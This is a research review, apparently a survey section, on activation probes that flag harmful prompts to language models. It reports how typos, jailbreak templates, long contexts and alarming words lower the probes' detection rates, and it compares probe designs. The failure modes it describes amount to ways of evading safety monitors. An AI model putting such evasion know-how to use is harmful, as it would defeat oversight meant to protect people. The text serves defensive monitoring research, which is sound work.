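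Yet Llama 3 was the more robust of the two. With three kinds of character edit, it still solved 87% to 90% of the problems it had solved without edits, compared with 60% to 72% for Phi-3.5. Labiosa and colleagues did not study harmful prompts, but their results raise the question of whether typos would have affected David and colleagues' probe less in an earlier layer. David and colleagues tested the effect of typos only at layer 31, the last layer of a Llama model, where disturbances have had the most layers to build up.

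### A small fall in AUROC and a large loss of detection

For the probe experiments, David and colleagues used 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets, about a third of them malicious. They applied a frozen linear probe to prompts with one to five edits, 3.3 on average. The edits, mostly near the end of the message, were two neighbouring-key typos, a misplaced capital and changes to the final punctuation. They edited benign and malicious prompts in the same way.

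"Malicious" here includes prompt injections, jailbreaks and scam messages as well as harmful requests, which makes it broader than in most of the experiments described so far. AdvBench and HarmBench supply only 920 of the roughly 54,600 malicious prompts, less than 2%, so the results mainly reflect other kinds of attack.

The edits lowered the TPR at 1% FPR by 12 percentage points but AUROC by only 0.0055. Both figures can be right because AUROC is the average TPR over every possible false positive rate:

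AUROC = ∫ TPR(f) df, for f from 0 to 1

where f is the false positive rate. The stretch from 0 to 1% makes up only a hundredth of this average. A loss of 12 percentage points along that whole stretch would lower AUROC by just 0.0012. At higher false positive rates the typos made much less difference. The TPR at 5% FPR, for example, fell from 99.5% to 96.7%, and these smaller losses over a wider range account for most of the fall in AUROC.

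The changes in the two measures look more alike when both are expressed as errors. The share of malicious–benign pairs in the wrong order rose nearly fourfold, from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 130. The share of malicious prompts that the probe missed at a 1% false positive rate rose more than fivefold, from 2.6% to 14.6%.

The 12-point loss remained after David and colleagues reset the threshold for the misspelled prompts, because the typos barely changed most scores but pushed a minority in each class towards those of the other class. On what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1, the median malicious prompt's score hardly changed, but the worst-affected 5% lost at least 0.49. Among benign prompts, 5% gained at least 0.185.

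The median may look unchanged partly because of the probability scale. A probability can fall from 0.9999 to 0.999 without any visible change, even though the underlying score s has dropped by 2.3. The scores of many prompts may have moved by similar amounts, with a visible change in probability only for prompts that started nearer the boundary.

### Reading one token or many

The probe's weakness could come from its simplicity or from its reliance on a single token. To find out which, David and colleagues replaced the linear probe with a small neural network applied to the same token. Under the same edits, the network lost 12.5 percentage points and the linear probe lost 12.0, so a more flexible boundary did not help when the edits moved the hidden state.

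They then tested four probes that use more of the prompt. One averages the last 16 hidden states and applies a linear classifier. The other three follow designs that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* to detect when users ask Google's Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. These three pass each token's hidden state through a small neural network and combine the results over the whole message. Let yⱼ be the network's output for token j out of n.

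- The MLP probe reduces each yⱼ to a single number and takes the plain average, (1/n) Σ yⱼ.
- The attention probe takes a weighted average, Σ aⱼ (v·yⱼ), with weights aⱼ = exp(q·yⱼ) / Σ exp(q·yₖ), where the second sum runs over all tokens k. Training sets both v, which scores the tokens, and q, which decides how much each one counts.
- The MultiMax probe keeps only the highest-scoring token, max (v·yⱼ).

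The attention and MultiMax probes in this experiment each run ten separate versions of their calculation, called heads, and add the results. Kramár and colleagues introduced MultiMax for long prompts, where averaging over thousands of harmless tokens can hide a short harmful passage.

David and colleagues tested all five probes with the clustered edits described above and with a harsher disturbance, a typo in every second word. They intended the typos as a stress test, not as an imitation of real users. The table shows how many percentage points each probe's TPR at 1% FPR fell.

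| Probe | Tokens read | Clustered typos | Scattered typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | End-of-turn marker | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Linear on an average | Last 16 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| MLP | Whole message | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention | Whole message | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| MultiMax | Whole message | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Clustered typos barely affected any probe that read more than one token. Averaging over 16 tokens reduces a change at one of them to a sixteenth of its size, and averaging over a whole message reduces it further. The malicious content was evidently still readable from the rest of the prompt, and the single-token probe had read from the worst position.

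The first row supports the same conclusion. Misspelling half the words in a message harmed the single-token probe less than three or four edits near the end did. If typos worked mainly by making the malicious content unrecognisable, misspelling half the words should have done more harm. The edits near the end include changes to the punctuation immediately before the marker, which the scattered typos leave alone, so an edit's distance from the marker seems to matter more than the number of edits.

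Scattered typos leave no undamaged region for an average to draw on. David and colleagues suggest that the attention and MultiMax probes hold up better because they can give more weight to the tokens that still carry a clear signal, whereas the MLP probe weights every token equally. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because the linear probe on the last 16 tokens also weights them equally and lost only 4.5 points. That probe differs from the MLP probe in how much text it covers and in having no neural network to transform each token, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these two differences.

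Selecting the strongest token helps when a typo hides the most incriminating word in a malicious prompt, because another word can take its place. But a typo that raises the score of one word in a benign prompt may be enough to cause a false alarm, which may partly explain why MultiMax still lost 3.9 points.

### What the repairs recover

David and colleagues tried two repairs that help show whether the distinction at the marker had weakened or only moved. Both still use a linear probe that reads a single token.

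The first repair was to train the probe on misspelled text. Each training prompt received a random combination of one to four edits, and the researchers then tested the probe on the same fixed set of edits as before. The second was to append a neutral text of about 30 tokens after the user's message and read the hidden state at the end of it. The typos are then at least that far back, so most of their effect should have faded. The software processes the neutral text on a temporary branch of the model's key–value cache (the stored intermediate results for earlier tokens) and discards the branch before the model replies, so the text doesn't affect the answer.

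| Linear probe | Clean prompts caught | Misspelled prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Trained on misspelled text | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| Read after the added text | 99.3% | 98.65% |

Retraining the probe on misspelled text recovered 8.4 of the 12 points lost, which is the best evidence that the model still separated harmful from harmless prompts. The retrained probe used the same token and layer as the original and differed only in its weights. Both classes contained misspellings, so detecting them could not have improved its score. At least two-thirds of the loss therefore occurred because the original probe's boundary was in the wrong place for misspelled text.

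The other 3.7 points may be a real weakening of the distinction at the marker. But the random combinations used in training did not match the test edits exactly and omitted the typo a few words before the end. A probe trained on exactly the test edits might have recovered more, so 93.8% is better seen as a minimum for what a linear boundary can achieve on this text.

David and colleagues trained the probe that reads after the added text only on clean prompts, so it counts as a frozen probe for typos. It still lost only 0.6 points, which means the boundary learned from clean prompts holds almost completely at this later position. The hidden state there can draw on every earlier token, so the result shows that the information was still available somewhere in the model. It doesn't show that the information was intact at the original marker, which training a probe on misspelled text largely does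 show.

Placing the added text in a separate system message, rather than in the user's own message, roughly halved the remaining rotation. The extra processing took less than 4 milliseconds for a single request and between 71 and 135 milliseconds for 32 requests at once.

Retraining a probe on altered text does not always restore the separation. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether ten models still separate true statements from false ones after superficial changes, namely typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order and translation. They fitted new probes to each altered version of the text. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original form, but it fell as the changes made the statements less predictable to the model. The decline was steepest for Llama 3.1 70B and very small for Gemma 3 4B.

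This contrast makes the recovery in David and colleagues' experiment more informative, because it shows that retraining can fail to restore a distinction under typos. Truth may be more vulnerable than malicious intent because it often depends on one exact name or number, whereas a malicious prompt usually gives several clues to its purpose. The results for translation fit this pattern. Relative to how unpredictable it made the text, translation damaged the separation of true from false more than the other changes did, but in He and colleagues' study a probe for harmful biology requests worked almost equally well in other languages.

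The two experiments also differ in ways unrelated to truth or harm. David and colleagues trained on about 135,000 prompts, many times more than the question sets used by Haller and colleagues, which may have made recovery easier. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer on unaltered statements and kept it for the altered ones, so they may have missed a separation that survived in another layer.

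### Whether the models still understood the prompts

All of this assumes that the typos left the meaning intact. To check, David and colleagues collected the three models' replies to 50 benign prompts and 50 malicious ones from HarmBench, each written without typos, with clustered typos and with scattered typos. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, then compared the replies to each clean prompt with the replies to its misspelled versions. It declined to judge six pairs of replies, all based on one request about biosecurity, which left 594.

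The judge rated intent as preserved 94.6% of the time overall. Adding up the results for the separate models gives 98.7% for clustered typos and 90.6% for scattered ones. The single-token probe dropped 12 points under clustered typos, even though they almost never changed how the models interpreted the request. Misunderstanding is therefore unlikely to explain that drop, though it could explain part of the drop under scattered typos.

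The check is weaker for malicious prompts than for benign ones. The judge had to infer from the model's reply what the model had understood, and a brief refusal reveals little about that. A model that refused both versions of a prompt in the same words would probably pass, even if it had misread the second.

The replies changed more often than the apparent understanding did. The judge rated the two replies equivalent in substance in about 88% of pairs with clustered typos and 66% of pairs with scattered ones. Among the 294 malicious pairs, 27 changed between refusing and complying. In 15 of these, the clean prompt got a refusal and the misspelled one got an answer, and the other 12 went the opposite way. Typos therefore made the decision less stable but didn't push it strongly in one direction.

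Most of the changes came from scattered typos. David and colleagues report rates of 20% for Llama, 16% for Gemma and 8% for Qwen3 in that condition. They present these as changes towards compliance, but the rates add up to about 22 pairs, and there were only 15 changes towards compliance in total, so the rates probably include changes in both directions. That would leave only about five changes for clustered typos. Clustered typos damaged the single-token probe most, but would then have affected refusals least. With 50 malicious prompts, this at most suggests that the probe's errors and the model's errors have different causes.

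### Datasets that the probe has not seen

The results so far come from random splits. When David and colleagues held out whole datasets, the probes' performance fell far more than it did with typos. Seven of the 29 datasets contain both malicious and benign prompts, so TPR at 1% FPR can be calculated for each. Even without typos, the single-token linear probe caught an average of 38.9% of the malicious prompts, compared with 97.4% for familiar datasets. The attention probe, the best of the five designs, caught 46.3%.

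Clustered typos lowered the linear probe's average by another 3.5 points and scattered ones by 5.3. These losses look modest mainly because the probe often did poorly even on clean prompts. On one dataset it caught only 2.4% of clean malicious prompts, and the typos happened to raise this to 6.2%. On the two datasets where it worked well on clean prompts, clustered typos reduced its catch rate from 93.5% to 85.4% and from 82.4% to 71.2%, which is close to the loss on familiar data.

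At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the linear probe detected 96% of AdvBench prompts but only 43% of HarmBench prompts when each dataset was left out of its training. It also flagged 99.6% of the prompts in a benign collection of conversations about using software tools. If probes learn a mixture of intent and dataset features, as David and colleagues concluded, the distinction that survived the typos is presumably the same mixture, so its survival does not show that intent alone could still be detected.

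The added text was also less effective on unfamiliar datasets. It raised the linear probe's average TPR on clean prompts from 38.9% to 47.2%, but clustered typos then lowered that rate by 4.5 points, slightly more than they had without the added text. On misspelled prompts, the probe still caught about 43% of harmful prompts with the added text, compared with 35% without it.

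## Whether the answer depends on where in the prompt one reads

Clustered typos reduced detection by 12 percentage points for David and colleagues' single-token probe, but by less than one point for the probes that read more of the message. Disguised prompts may create a similar problem, because a disguise can put a lot of text between the harmful request and the token the probe reads. Reading only the last token is still common. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), for example, classifies prompts from the last token's hidden state in the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B. If the evidence of harm has weakened by that token, the probe can fail even though the model clearly represented the harm earlier in the prompt.

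### Why the last token can miss the request

In principle, the last token is a good place to read because its hidden state, as *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) notes, summarises everything before it. But the summary can leave things out, because the hidden state has the same length for a prompt of 20 tokens as for one of 2,000, and training shapes it mainly to predict the next token. The harm in a plain request matters for that prediction, since the next token probably begins a refusal, but after a disguised request the next token may depend more on instructions about format or persona.

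Text that comes after a request cannot change the hidden states at the request itself, so these are better protected than the states at the final token. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an attacker supplies the beginning of the model's reply. The activations at the final token then resemble those of harmless compliance, although the harmful instruction is still present earlier in the input.

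Studies of other properties also suggest that the last token is a weak choice. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested six methods on Llama 3.3 70B for detecting conversations where a model's reply could have serious consequences. The last-token probe did consistently poorly, and the best probes used every token. This ranking may not hold for harmful requests, since the stakes of a conversation often depend on its whole context. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared last-token, average and attention-weighted readings for deception, high stakes and sycophancy, and found that the best choice depended on the behaviour and the data.

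### Disguised prompts that a last-token probe missed

Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, tested harmful requests directly. The probes follow the design of SafeSwitch, a safeguard that Han, Qian and colleagues (2025) presented in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*. SafeSwitch estimates the risk of a harmful reply as

P(harmful reply) = P(harmful request) × P(model complies)

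SafeSwitch alters the model's output layer to make a refusal more likely when the product of its two probability estimates exceeds 0.5. Neither estimate can be more than 1, so the safeguard stays off whenever the estimate for the request is below 0.5.

Doda examined the probe that judges the request. This probe compresses the hidden state at the last prompt token to 64 numbers before classifying the request. Doda used a separate probe for each of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 3 7B, trained only on plain harmful and harmless prompts. The main test used harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, first in plain form and then inside jailbreak templates from HarmBench, which gave 900 disguised prompts per model. Doda measured false alarms on the safe prompts in XSTest.

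| Model | Plain requests caught | Disguised requests caught | Disguised requests missed | XSTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 250 | 23.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 118 | 32.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 328 | 36.0% |

The probes missed between 13% and 36% of the disguised requests. A lower threshold would have caught more, but the false-alarm rate on XSTest was already high. Making the probe larger did not reliably help. When Doda widened the compressed layer from 64 to 1,024 numbers, detection rose to 78.0% on Llama but fell to 55.7% on OLMo.

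The directions that the probes had learned also captured little of what set the missed prompts apart from harmless ones. Doda took the average difference between missed disguised prompts and plain harmless ones, and calculated how much of its squared length lay within the 64 dimensions available to the probe. The share was 2.4% to 3.5%, compared with 9.0% to 12.6% for the difference between harmful and harmless training prompts. A random direction in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would average 64/4,096, or 1.6%. However, much of the difference between the missed and harmless prompts may come from the disguise and not the harm.

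Doda then applied the same frozen probes to every token of the missed prompts. Token matching located the original request in 87 of the missed prompts for Llama, 65 for Mistral and 127 for OLMo, together 40% of all misses. In all of these, the probe scored at least one token of the request above its threshold. For Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, while the score at the prompt's last token averaged 0.174. By contrast, plain harmful requests averaged at least 0.889 at the last token for all three models.

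This is weaker evidence than it seems that the probes would have caught the prompts by reading earlier, because the highest of many scores is likely to be high even when a prompt is safe. When Doda used the highest score anywhere in the prompt, the probes flagged 100% of the disguised prompts but also 100% of the safe XSTest prompts. For Llama, the XSTest prompts had an average highest score of 0.998 and an average last-token score of 0.229, almost the same pattern as the missed harmful prompts.

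The XSTest figure may exaggerate the problem. The probes were trained only on last tokens, so their scores at other positions may be unreliable. If the maximum included the chat template's opening tokens, a high score on any of them would flag every prompt, because their hidden states are the same whatever the user writes. A fairer control would put harmless requests into the same jailbreak templates and take the highest score within each request. Without that control, Doda's result shows that the probes respond to the tokens of the request, but not whether its harmfulness is the reason.

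### Scoring the whole path

Doda's alternative treats the prompt as a path through activation space. It works as follows.

1. Principal component analysis finds the 64 directions along which the token hidden states of the training prompts vary most. Each token in the user's text becomes a point z with 64 coordinates, and a text of T tokens becomes a sequence z₁, …, z_T.
2. A hidden Markov model describes such sequences. It assumes that the sequence is always in one of two unobserved modes and switches between them with fixed probabilities. Each mode produces points from its own normal distribution.
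3. Doda fits one of these models to plain harmful prompts and another to plain harmless ones.
4. A new prompt gets the score

s = (1/T) · [log p_harmful(z₁, …, z_T) − log p_harmless(z₁, …, z_T)]

A high score means the harmful model fits the path better. Dividing by T keeps the score from growing just because the text is longer. Doda chose the threshold that best separated the training prompts, without using any disguised prompts or XSTest.

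| Model | Last-token misses recovered | All disguised requests caught | XSTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 236 of 250 | 98.1% | 9.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 106 of 118 | 97.0% | 15.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 310 of 328 | 97.0% | 6.0% |

The trajectory model caught more disguised requests than the last-token probe and flagged fewer safe prompts, so the improvement can't come from a lower threshold alone. However, the safe prompts were short, plain questions, while every harmful prompt in the main test carried a jailbreak template, so a method that responded to the templates themselves would produce the same figures. Length may also be a cue, since longer prompts tended to score higher in five of the six combinations of model and prompt collection, with rank correlations between 0.25 and 0.48. Doda calls for tests with jailbreaks of controlled length and presents the method as a diagnostic,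 not a detector ready for use.

It is also unclear whether the path's shape matters. Doda compared the trajectory model against the highest token score, but not against a probe trained on the average of all tokens, so the advantage may come from using evidence from the whole text rather than from the path's shape.

### When one alarming word decides

A probe that reads every token and keeps the highest score has more chances to raise a false alarm as the text gets longer. Suppose that each harmless token has a probability q of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. A harmless text of n tokens then sets off an alarm with probability

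1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at one in a million, the probability is 0.1% for a text of 1,000 tokens but 59% for one of 900,000. Averaging can instead dilute the signal from a short harmful request, since 100 tokens would make up only one nine-thousandth of the longer text.

Kramár and colleagues measured both effects with prompts that contained whole codebases, some of which had a request for help with a cyberattack inserted. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table covers probes trained only on much shorter text.

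| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, linear probe | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Highest token (MultiMax) | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Highest token, with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Highest attention-weighted average in any 10-token window | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The plain-average probe missed only 13.69% of short attacks, so its failure on long ones came mostly from dilution. Short windows avoided most of the dilution without letting a single token determine the result. When Kramár and colleagues trained an attention probe on long prompts as well as short ones, it missed only 1.34% of long attacks and flagged 1.17% of harmless prompts, but the training cost 22 times as much. The hidden states evidently contained the information needed to detect long attacks, but averaging across tokens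 had obscured it.

### Requiring sustained evidence

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) also use windows of tokens for the probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a safeguard for Anthropic's Claude models. During training, they average the scores of 16 successive tokens so that one misleading token cannot cause a whole conversation to be classified as harmful. They then give the most weight to the windows with the highest scores, because much of a harmful conversation is harmless and its early part should not count as harmful.

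He and colleagues argue that this weighting still allows a few technical terms to dominate. Their method scores conversations, including the model's replies, and keeps the 16-token windows but changes how training uses them. If z(t) is the linear probe's score at token t, the window average is

z̄(t) = (1/M) · [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−M+1)], with M = 16

The score for the whole conversation is the average of the K highest windows:

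S = (1/K) · Σ z̄(t), over the K highest windows, with K = 8

The training loss compares S with the conversation's label. For harmless conversations only, it also includes a penalty for uneven scores:

V = Σ p(t) · (z̄(t) − μ)² / Σ p(t)

Here p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z̄(t)/2)), which gives more weight to suspicious windows, and μ is the average of z̄(t) with the same weights. The loss includes the term 0.01V. He and colleagues leave harmful conversations out of the penalty because their incriminating passages may be far apart.

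Two texts of 200 tokens each illustrate what the windows do. A score above 0 counts as harmful. In the first text, one alarming word scores 14 and every other token scores −2. In the second, each token in a run of 24 scores 2 and the rest score −2.

| Rule | One alarming word | Sustained evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Highest token | 14 | 2 |
| Average of all tokens | −1.92 | −1.52 |
| Average of the 8 highest windows | −1 | 2 |

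The highest-token rule flags both texts and ranks the isolated word as far more suspicious. The plain average flags neither. Only the window rule flags the sustained passage but not the single word, because the windows containing that word average (14 − 15 × 2)/16 = −1.

The example also shows that requiring eight windows gives less protection than it seems to. Successive windows overlap, so one word appears in 16 of them and can be in all eight of the highest-scoring ones. A single word scoring above 30 would still flag the text. The requirement matters more for short passages, because only a run of at least 23 tokens can fill all eight windows. The uneven-score penalty is also small. If the first text is harmless, V is about 0.10, which adds only 0.001 to a loss of 0.31.

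The changes nevertheless made a large difference in He and colleagues' biology tests. They report that the share of harmful conversations caught at a 1% false positive rate rose by 35.55% relative to strong earlier probes that also score text as it arrives. If this is a relative increase, a probe that caught 60% of harmful conversations would now catch 81%. He and colleagues could also mean percentage points, which is how they express a gain of 16.80% in log-space AUROC. That measure covers false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives the lowest rates more weight than ordinary AUROC does.

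For Llama 3.1 8B, log-space AUROC rose from 65.35% with Cunningham and colleagues' training method to 78.83% with the eight-window average, and to 82.15% when the penalty was added. In the chemistry tests, the same two changes raised it only from 78.93% to 81.68%, a gain about as large as the variation between repeated training runs. The method had no clear advantage on general high-stakes conversations, which were about a tenth as long. Sustained evidence is probably harder to find in a short text, so the best rule for long conversations may not be the best for a single-sentence prompt.

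To test the effect of alarming words, He and colleagues wrote harmless prompts around 64 terms associated with biological weapons, in settings such as crossword clues, translations and spelling corrections. A language model removed any prompt that seemed even slightly suspicious, leaving 448. Every probe, as well as a language model fine-tuned as a classifier, had a lower AUROC on this set than on the main biology tests. The new method beat Cunningham and colleagues' method by 1.53 percentage points on Llama and 2.66 on Qwen3, but was second best on both models. It also flagged questions about strategy in a computer game about spreading a disease. Technical language continues throughout such a conversation, so averaging over more of the conversation does not remove the false alarm.

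### What a failed probe establishes

Doda found that, at the last token, a boundary learned from plain prompts missed many disguised ones. A probe trained on disguised prompts at that position might still have separated harmful from harmless, but Doda did not train one. Zhang and colleagues did, and the drop in accuracy they found is better evidence that the distinction had weakened there. But we can infer little from that drop about the tokens of the request, where Chowdhury and colleagues found that roleplay left the average difference largely intact.

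Harmful and harmless prompts can be inseparable at the last token but still separable elsewhere in the prompt. A result for the last token can be enough for an engineer whose monitor reads only that token. To support the broader claim that the prompts are not separable at all, a study would have to train probes on the disturbed prompts at many positions, and on combinations of positions, and find that all of them fail. A study that tries only one position should state which token it read and limit its conclusion to that token. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) states which position it reads and why, then repeats the analysis at another position, with the same qualitative result.

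The probes in He and colleagues' study read the whole text, so a badly chosen token cannot explain why they failed on unfamiliar encodings. But the probes were frozen, and retrained ones might have done better.

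## Whether probes read harm or alarming words

A probe that uses the whole prompt can still respond to the wrong thing in it. In He and colleagues' study, for example, a probe raised false alarms about a computer game. To find out whether a probe detects harm or just alarming language, experimenters need prompts that contain one without the other.

Alarming words do affect the hidden states that many probes read. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, appended single words to 96 prompts. They used 24 pairs, each with an alarming word and a neutral one of similar length, such as "bomb" and "garden". For every prompt p and word pair w, they took the difference between the two hidden states just before the answer and split it into four parts:

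D(p, w) = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p, w)

Here μ is common to all cases, A depends on the prompt, B on the word pair, and I on the combination. In Qwen3.5-4B, μ made up 30% of the squared length of the differences and B only 15%, so different alarming words moved the hidden state in much the same direction. When the researchers estimated μ from some prompts and words and tested it on others, 95% of the differences pointed the same way along it. But at the word's own token, 70% to 88% of the difference was specific to the word. Because the added words were unrelated to the requests, a probe that reads just before the answer could pick up the shared shift whatever the user was asking for.

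### How to separate alarm from harm

XSTest's prompts are suitable because the harmful and harmless ones share alarming words. A probe that responds only to "kill" gives similar scores to questions about killing a Python process and killing a person, so its AUROC stays near 0.5.

Holding out each safe type together with its unsafe contrast keeps the probe from learning that "process" goes with safe prompts and "person" with unsafe ones. The probe then has to classify questions about killing after training only on other types, such as requests for definitions or questions about historical events.

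Some verbal cues may remain even then, and a text-only baseline on the same split measures how well those cues alone separate harmful from harmless prompts. The usual choice is a logistic classifier on TF-IDF features, which are word counts with less weight on words that occur in most prompts. It can do very well on ordinary collections, with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreak data in Lee and Kondor's *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026).

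Another approach is to delete the revealing text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* does this for probes that detect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Removing the tokens that revealed the behaviour lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. Deletion is less useful for harmful requests, because the revealing text is often the request itself.

### The test on XSTest

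Tsatsos combined shared words, held-out types and a text-only baseline in one experiment on four base models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, and the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5. Because these were base models, the probes were unlikely to be detecting a refusal signal.

The 450 XSTest prompts come in ten safe and eight unsafe types, which Tsatsos merged into eight groups. Six groups contain one safe type and its unsafe contrast, with 25 prompts of each type. The other two, on discrimination and privacy, each contain two safe types that share an unsafe contrast. Tsatsos tested the probe on each group after training it on the other seven.

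The test group was also not used to choose the layer. For every layer, Tsatsos fitted a difference-of-means classifier on six of the seven training groups and scored it on the seventh, leaving each group out in turn. The logistic probe used the layer with the best average score. For Llama, the chosen layer ranged from 12 to 23, depending on the test group.

Four text-only classifiers had the same training and test groups. The one using single words had an AUROC of 0.679, and adding pairs of neighbouring words raised it to 0.680. A classifier using sequences of three to five characters reached 0.728, and one using only the prompt's length reached 0.508. Tsatsos compared the probes with the best of the four, which slightly favours the baseline.

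Tsatsos then trained one probe per model on all of XSTest and applied it to 2,474 other prompts. These were the toxic prompts and the alarming but harmless prompts from OR-Bench described earlier, plus 500 ordinary Alpaca instructions. The OR-Bench AUROCs in the table measure how well each probe separates the toxic prompts from the alarming but harmless ones.

| Model | XSTest AUROC | Lead over text-only | OR-Bench AUROC | Lead over text-only | Alarming harmless prompts flagged |
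|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.15 | 0.747 | 0.11 | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.18 | 0.669 | 0.03 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.17 | 0.702 | 0.06 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.20 | 0.840 | 0.20 | 29% |

On XSTest, every probe beat the text-only baseline in all eight test groups. A classifier that reacts only to alarming words could not have done this, because those words appear in both harmful and harmless prompts. The probes must have used information about how the words were combined or about the words around them.

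The confidence intervals for the XSTest results are too narrow. Tsatsos computed each one as the average over the eight test groups plus or minus 2.36 · s/√8, where s is the standard deviation of the eight results. This formula assumes that the results are independent, but any two of the probes share six of their seven training groups. If the results had a correlation of 0.3, for example, the correct interval would be about twice as wide. Because a single dataset isn't enough to estimate the true correlation, Tsatsos calls the intervals nominal and relies on the agreement between the four model families. That agreement is weaker evidence than four independent confirmations would be, because all the models were tested on the same prompts in the same groups.

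Tsatsos obtained the OR-Bench intervals by resampling the test prompts, which avoids this problem. The intervals reflect only chance variation in the choice of test prompts, with a single probe per model and OR-Bench's labels taken as correct. For Llama, the probe's interval still overlapped with the text-only baseline's.

### The effect of harder harmless prompts

On OR-Bench, the text-only baseline fell from 0.728 to 0.640, and the probes fell by more. Labelling errors could lower both, but they can't explain why the probe on Llama scored only 0.669, since the probe on the largest Qwen model scored 0.840 with the same labels. Some of what the probes learned from XSTest was apparently specific to how its prompts were written. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports a comparable loss for probes trained on separate kinds of harm in Llama 3.1 8B. Their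 average accuracy fell from 90% on familiar test data to 65% on unfamiliar data.

The probes' measured performance depended heavily on the choice of harmless prompts. When Tsatsos compared the same toxic prompts with Alpaca instructions instead of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, every probe had an AUROC between 0.944 and 0.998. At their default threshold, the base-model probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of the Alpaca instructions. But they flagged about a third of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so an evaluation with only the toxic prompts and Alpaca instructions would have understated their false alarm rate.

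Layer choice may matter more when the harmless prompts are ones that models tend to refuse. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, plotted last-token hidden states from Llama 2 7B Chat along their main directions of variation. Harmful prompts were distinguishable from these harmless ones at layer 13, but the two groups overlapped increasingly in deeper layers. A linear boundary might still separate them there, along a direction the plots do not show.

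### Why a rotation need not cost separation

Tsatsos extended the earlier test of reasoning models to instruction-tuned chat models and to OR-Bench. Across the reasoning and chat models, the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35° relative to the predecessor models, but the unchanged probe's AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC. In the reasoning models, directions built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", had rotated by similar amounts.

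This is because movement at right angles to a probe's weights w doesn't change its output. Suppose the class averages differ by 4 units along w, with a standard deviation of 1, and further training adds a difference of 2.5 units in a perpendicular direction. The line between the averages turns by 32°, but the classes are still 4 units apart along w, so the frozen probe works as well as before. A retrained probe could also use the new difference, but it would gain little if prompts of both classes vary widely in that direction. With a standard deviation of 5 there, the best achievable separation would rise only from 4 to 4.03 standard deviations.

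### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

XSTest pairs prompts that share an alarming word, but their subjects often differ, such as a person in one and a computer process in the other. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, kept the subject the same and varied what the user wanted done. For instance, one request might involve adapting a malicious program for unauthorised use, and its partner analysing such a program during an authorised investigation. Language models generated the candidates, and Schwarz reviewed every pair by hand. The main collection has 70 pairs, and three others bring the total to 450.

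Schwarz fitted a difference-of-means direction to 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, after stripping final punctuation so that the probe could not use a full stop to tell the classes apart. For each prompt, the method took the largest value of each coordinate over the first 64 tokens. Schwarz used a second sample of the same size to choose the layer and set a threshold that caught about 95% of harmful prompts. Without further changes, Schwarz then tested the probes on a broad comparison, AdvBench against XSTest's safe prompts, and on the matched pairs. The last two columns refer to the 70 matched pairs.

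| Model | AUROC, broad | AUROC, matched pairs | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 100% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 94.3% | 81.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 100% | 97.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 94.3% | 68.6% |

The probe for Llama flagged 69 of the 70 legitimate requests. At the same thresholds, the probes flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with the 40% to 80% that Wang and colleagues found. AdvBench and Alpaca both consist mostly of commands, so Schwarz's probes were unlikely to learn to associate questions with harm. That difference supports the suspicion that Wang and colleagues' probes reacted partly to the question form. It also makes the near-perfect broad AUROC less impressive, because that test compares harmful commands with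 harmless questions.

The probes still captured some information about the requested action, since the harmful request scored higher than its partner in 83% to 93% of the pairs. But scores varied so much between topics that a harmless request on one topic often scored higher than a harmful request on another. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using other matched pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was 23% to 33%.

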